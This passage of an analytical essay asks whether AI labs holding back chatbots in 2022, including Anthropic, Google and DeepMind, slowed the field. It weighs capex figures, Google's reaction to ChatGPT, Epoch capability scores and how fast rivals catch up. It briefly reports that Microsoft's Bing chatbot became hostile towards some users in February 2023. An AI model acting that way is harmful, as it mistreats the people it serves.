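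Another commenter calculated that if four big companies each invested $50 billion in AI in 2023, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, assuming $300,000 in pay per person and two dollars of equipment for each dollar of pay. That seemed impossible, so the commenter guessed that the four would spend about $50 billion in total. The $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT would be 20% of that, and scaling Christiano's calculation proportionally gives 8 to 10 weeks. This is close to the bottom of the first commenter's range, although someone who accepts the smaller total might also think ChatGPT moved less than $10 billion.

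The debate got a rough test in February, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became hostile towards some users. Several commenters assumed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation, without RLHF, though none of them knew how it had been trained. One took the hostility as evidence that a company could not sell a chatbot without RLHF. Another answered that Microsoft had done the training badly, since models trained only by imitation elsewhere didn't show the same faults.

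Conjecture, a London AI company set up to work on alignment, rejected Christiano's reasoning more broadly. It objected to the arguments that capabilities work matters little if others will soon do it, and that labs should draw out what existing models can do so that nobody is surprised later. It held that advancing capabilities does much more harm than it appears to, and that a merely plausible argument isn't enough to justify it. One problem is that every lab can use the first argument. If ten labs each bring an advance forward by a week because another lab would soon have made it, the field ends up ten weeks ahead, and each lab can still describe its own share as trivial.

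### Spending before and after ChatGPT

The argument took place before anyone could see what companies would spend, but several years of figures are now available. The clearest are for capital expenditure (capex), or spending on buildings and equipment, by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. The second column below comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The third shows what capex would be if it had kept growing at its average rate between 2020 and 2022, about 28% a year.

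| Year | Capex, $ billion | Earlier growth continued, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | |
| 2021 | 131 | |
| 2022 | 159 | 159 |
| 2023 | 154 | 204 |
| 2024 | 241 | 261 |
| 2025 | 416 | 334 |
| 2026 | 777 | 427 |

Spending fell slightly in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, and didn't overtake the earlier trend until 2025. That trend is crude because it is drawn through two years of pandemic growth, when Amazon in particular was also building warehouses. Still, total investment didn't jump suddenly after November 2022. The 2026 figure probably includes estimates, but Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, also found that four companies' spending could pass $700 billion, up from about $410 billion.

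Although total capex fell in 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, raised its own by 45%, or $12.8 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024). The other large companies together must therefore have cut theirs. Capex covers buildings and equipment of every kind, though, so these figures don't show how much computing power any lab used to train its models.

Many observers connect the boom with ChatGPT. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at the market research firm SRG, told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT came out and "AI fever took hold". That timing fits more than one cause. In *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead measures growth from the launch of GPT-4 and puts it at 70% a year. The two launches were 104 days apart, too close for annual figures to separate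 them.

The commenter's two guesses from 2023 have aged differently. The total of $200 billion to $500 billion looks too high at its upper end, since the hyperscalers' entire capex that year was $154 billion, including buildings that had nothing to do with AI. The $10 billion now looks small beside the later increases. To follow Christiano's suggestion and ask how far ChatGPT moved the money forward, suppose that spending is *K* dollars in some year and grows by a factor of *g* each year. If the launch brought the whole curve forward by *t* years, it added

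$$K\left(1 - g^{-t}\right)$$

dollars in that year. With *K* at $241 billion for 2024 and *g* at 1.7, an extra $10 billion corresponds to a boom that arrived about four weeks early. A boom that arrived three months early would have added about $30 billion in 2024 and nearly $100 billion in 2026. The commenter's $10 billion and the top of Christiano's one to four weeks are therefore compatible, if one reads the $10 billion as spending in 2024. Neither figure reveals how early the boom really was.

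### Google's reaction, and the chatbots it already had

Google's behaviour is better evidence of cause than the totals, because people inside the company linked it to ChatGPT at the time. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* relayed a Bloomberg report that Google had declared a "code red" and wanted to add generative AI within months to all its services with more than a billion users. The New York Times had reported plans for more than 20 AI products that year. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was personally involved in product development.

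Google showed its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, after Microsoft announced one for Bing. A video of the demonstration contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and shares in Google's parent company fell sharply. Fortune (2023) reported that an employee at a staff meeting called the demonstration "demoralizing" and asked what had happened. Companies make this sort of mistake when they hurry, but one error in a video doesn't prove that Google tested less than it would have otherwise.

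According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computers and train one giant model, but Google's leaders resisted the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. GPT-3 did persuade DeepMind, a separate lab within the same group, to put more resources into language models, while researchers at Meta asked their leaders to do the same without success. In Hao's account, a research result could persuade scientists, but only a popular product persuaded the executives who controlled the money. If that pattern is general, Anthropic, which feared a race, was right to publish its papers and hold back its chatbot in 2022.

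An early Claude might not have caused the same alarm. Microsoft threatened Google's main business directly because it had a search engine and the money to put OpenAI's model into it, and Anthropic had neither. Like GPT-3, Claude might have worried Google's researchers but not its executives.

Google also had its own chatbots. At a conference in October 2025, Pichai recalled an internal one that "became famous because there was an engineer at Google who thought it was sentient", as quoted in NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. This was LaMDA, which Google had built for open-ended conversation. Pichai said Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line", but it still had many problems and the risk of releasing it was high. He said he was excited when ChatGPT came out because he "knew the window had shifted". Google then started work on Gemini and merged its Google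 Brain research group with DeepMind.

DeepMind described another chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022. It had trained Sparrow with feedback from people, who compared its answers and judged whether it had broken rules, such as a rule against making threats. Sparrow could search the web for evidence to support its answers. DeepMind presented it as a research project and didn't release it to the public.

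DeepMind's Sparrow undermines the claim that only OpenAI and Anthropic had the means to do RLHF, though DeepMind didn't develop the idea independently. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on feedback training for language models, moved to DeepMind in 2019 and co-wrote the Sparrow paper.

By the autumn of 2022 Anthropic, Google and DeepMind all had working chatbots that they were keeping from the public, and OpenAI had the parts of one, which limited how much any one company could slow the field by holding back. If Pichai is right, Google would have released a chatbot in the first half of 2023 even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had launched anything. He had an incentive to say that Google was close, since people often accuse it of missing its chance, and Hao's account of reluctant executives suggests that his date may be too optimistic. But Google did have the technology, and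 its caution was genuine. Anthropic's decision to hold back in the summer of 2022 may have delayed the first popular chatbot by a few months, but only because other companies were also holding theirs back.

### Capabilities since 2022

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives some of the scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

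| Model | Lab | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| PaLM, unreleased | Google | April 2022 | 114.6 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | 135.2 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.3 |

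ChatGPT does not appear to have sped up the frontier at once. Among the models that Epoch AI lists, the best score on its capabilities index rose by less than a point in the eleven and a half months after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the faster growth to April 2024, about 16 months after ChatGPT, when the index went from gaining about 8 points a year to about 15. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40% around October 2024.

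The delay has more than one possible explanation. Companies need a year or more to order chips, install them and train a model, so money that ChatGPT attracted in early 2023 could well have produced better models in 2024. But Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, and to labs' heavier use of reinforcement learning. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

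The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check answers automatically. Epoch cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Training a model on automatically checked answers differs from feedback training but shares some of its algorithms and engineering, so labs that had learned to run RLHF on large models probably had a head start. The boom may also have paid for the experiments. Nobody has shown how much either contributed, and reasoning models might have arrived in 2024 even without ChatGPT.

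The index does offer a rough check on *d*. If the boom caused all of the increase from 8 to 15 points a year, 7 of the 15 points depend on it, and *d* is about 0.47, close to the value in the large case. If reasoning models would have arrived just as soon without the boom, *d* could be near zero. It could also exceed 0.47, because each new generation of models costs more to train, and without the boom a lack of money might have slowed progress below the old pace of 8 points a year.

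The hold's effect can't be measured directly. At 15 points a year, it would be 0.75 points on the index in the small case and about 4 in the large case. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-4 alone is 18 points wide (114.6 to 132.7), and Epoch warns that its estimates from before 2023 are particularly uncertain. Even if Anthropic did slow the field by three months, the difference would be too small to detect in these estimates.

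### How fast rivals catch up

Labs can also hold back a method while selling the product, as OpenAI did when it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored higher than o1-preview on Epoch's index and 3 points below the full o1, released in December. At 15 points a year, 3 points is about 2.4 months of progress.

These dates show that hiding a method doesn't guarantee a long lead. They don't show how much OpenAI's secrecy slowed DeepSeek, because DeepSeek may have started work on reasoning before o1 appeared, or what would have happened if OpenAI had kept o1 itself private. Every other lab learned from the announcement that long reasoning and reinforcement learning worked together, and knowing this may have helped DeepSeek more than not having the method slowed it.

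GPT-4 held its lead longer. No other lab's model beat its March 2023 score on the index until Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later. OpenAI withheld the training methods of both GPT-4 and o1, so secrecy doesn't explain the difference. Cost probably explains more of it, since a rival had to pretrain a very large model to match GPT-4, whereas DeepSeek could add reasoning to a model it already had. Feedback training is also cheap compared with pretraining, so a rival with a large enough model can adopt it quickly. A lab that wants to slow its rivals would gain more time by holding back a large model than by hiding how it applied feedback training.

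The gap between open-weight and closed models provides a continuing measure of how fast others catch up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025.

Holding a model back might slow the field by more than the lag of about four months. That lag is the time between a model everyone can use and an open-weight model that matches it, and developers of open-weight models can train on a public model's answers or learn from its success what is possible.

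Suppose a lab finishes a model in February, and an open-weight rival would match it four months after release. If the lab releases the model immediately, the rival matches it in June. Suppose the lab instead waits until June, as Anthropic did with its Mythos-class models. At one extreme, rivals work independently and still match the model in June, so the delay denies the public early access without slowing anyone. At the other, rivals need the released model to learn from and don't match it until October, so the delay slows them by the full four months.

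Real rivals probably fall somewhere between these extremes. A lag measured only on released models can't show where, because it leaves out models that stayed private. Evaluators could learn more by recording a private model's abilities when its lab finished it, then measuring how long other labs took to match them without seeing the model.
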